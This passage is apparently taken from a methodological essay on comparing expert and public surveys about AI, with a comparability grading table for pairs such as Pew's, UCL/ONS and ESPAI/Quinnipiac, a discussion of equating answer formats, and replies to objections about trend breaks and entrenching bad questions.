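- **Partly comparable:** both items measure the same construct and concern the same outcome, but the answer format, time span, population or date differs.
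- **Not comparable:** the items measure different constructs or concern clearly different outcomes.

The table applies the scheme to three pairs.

| Check | Pew's experts and public: AI's impact on the US | UCL's researchers and the ONS poll: benefits and risks | ESPAI and Quinnipiac: human survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Same | Same | Probability and concern |
| Outcome | Same | Same | Extinction or disempowerment, and a potential threat to survival |
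| Answer options | Same | Same | A percentage and four levels of concern |
| Introduction and earlier questions | Slightly different | Different | Different |
| Population | US experts and US adults | Researchers in 92 countries and the British public | International researchers and US adults |
| Dates | Within three months | 2024 and 2023 | 2023 and 2026 |
| Grade | Matched | Partly comparable | Not comparable |

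With a matched pair, a writer can report the size of the gap, as long as readers also learn who the experts were.

If an expert survey and a public survey are partly comparable, they can show the direction of the difference between the two groups and perhaps a range for its size. For example, the researchers in UCL's survey were 24 to 30 points more favourable than the British public about AI's balance of benefits and risks.

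The figures from ESPAI and Quinnipiac belong in separate sentences, each with its own question.

When two questions are only partly comparable, researchers can sometimes make them more so by converting answers from one format to the other. *Harmonizing single-question instruments for latent constructs with equating* (Singh, 2022) adapts a method for this from educational and psychological testing. Random halves of one population answer different versions of a question, and the researcher then matches the answers by rank.

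A pollster could repeat the Yahoo/YouGov question on AI destroying humanity, giving its verbal scale to a random half of the public sample and asking the other half for a percentage. If 53% of the first half called the outcome likely and 53% of the other half put its probability at 20% or more, "somewhat likely" would start at about 20%. Researchers could then compare the 53% in the original poll with the share of ESPAI respondents who gave 20% or more.

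This works better than lining up the ends of two scales, because the strength of the wording also affects how people answer. Singh gives the example that fewer people will agree with a statement that begins "I am passionate about" than with one that begins "I am interested in".

But matching ranks can't convert levels of concern into probabilities. The most concerned tenth of the public may not be the tenth who give the highest probabilities, and a conversion table would hide that. Singh warns that the method doesn't correct for differences in what two questions measure, so it can't make ESPAI and Quinnipiac comparable.

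### Objections

*New items break trends.* Anyone who runs a long survey series has good reason to resist new wording. The ESS avoids changes unless they are essential because, as Fitzgerald says, small ones can have a big impact on the results. When it decided to replace interviewers with web and paper questionnaires, it planned to use both methods for one round, each for half of the completed interviews in every country. The comparison will show how much the change affects each question.

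AI surveys could introduce a core module in the same gradual way, or add it without removing anything. One guide is the ISSP's rule that repeated questionnaires must take at least two-thirds of their items from earlier rounds. Splitting respondents between old and new items makes the results somewhat less precise. If ESPAI gave a new item to half of the 1,321 respondents to its general extinction question, the margin of error when opinion is evenly divided would rise from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

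Experts can answer questions worded for the public, though some will find the wording crude and a few may abandon the survey. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers answered the same questions as the public, with a one-sentence definition of subjective experience, a concept that philosophers have disputed for centuries. Pew put 58 items to both experts and the public. Technical questions can come after the shared ones, where they can't affect the comparison, and a comment box would let experts describe the questions they would have preferred. If many experts write that a question has no sensible answer, that is a reason to change it for both groups.

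In Gallup's interviews, many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers. This is some reason to doubt the objection that the public has no settled views on technical outcomes, although Lau and Nugroho want to see the full World Poll before drawing firm conclusions. The core module also asks about deaths, which people can understand without technical knowledge.

People can understand a question without having an answer to it, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute's test of answer formats strengthens the objection. To check whether people's answers are stable, a pollster could interview some of them again two weeks later. If their probabilities have changed at random while their levels of concern have stayed the same, the probability item isn't measuring a stable belief in the public, and nobody should compare it with the experts' answers. The other two items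 would still be usable.

*Standardizing an item can entrench a bad question.* This happened even in the careful European Social Survey (ESS). Its *Source Questionnaire Development* reports that people had trouble with the phrase "legal marital status", and that some regarded living together as a legal status. The ESS used the old measures for four rounds before introducing new ones in the fifth. It now spends 20 months developing each new set of questions, and before its tenth round a team reviewed the permanent questions item by item.

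AI changes faster than marriage law, so an AI module would need more frequent reviews, perhaps every two years. The names of the tools in its introduction will become outdated first. Pollsters should also keep asking their own questions alongside it. Roser's finding that Americans are more negative than positive about AI is convincing partly because five surveys with different wordings produced it. If they had all used one standard item, a flaw in that item would have affected every result, and their agreement would have made the flaw harder to notice.
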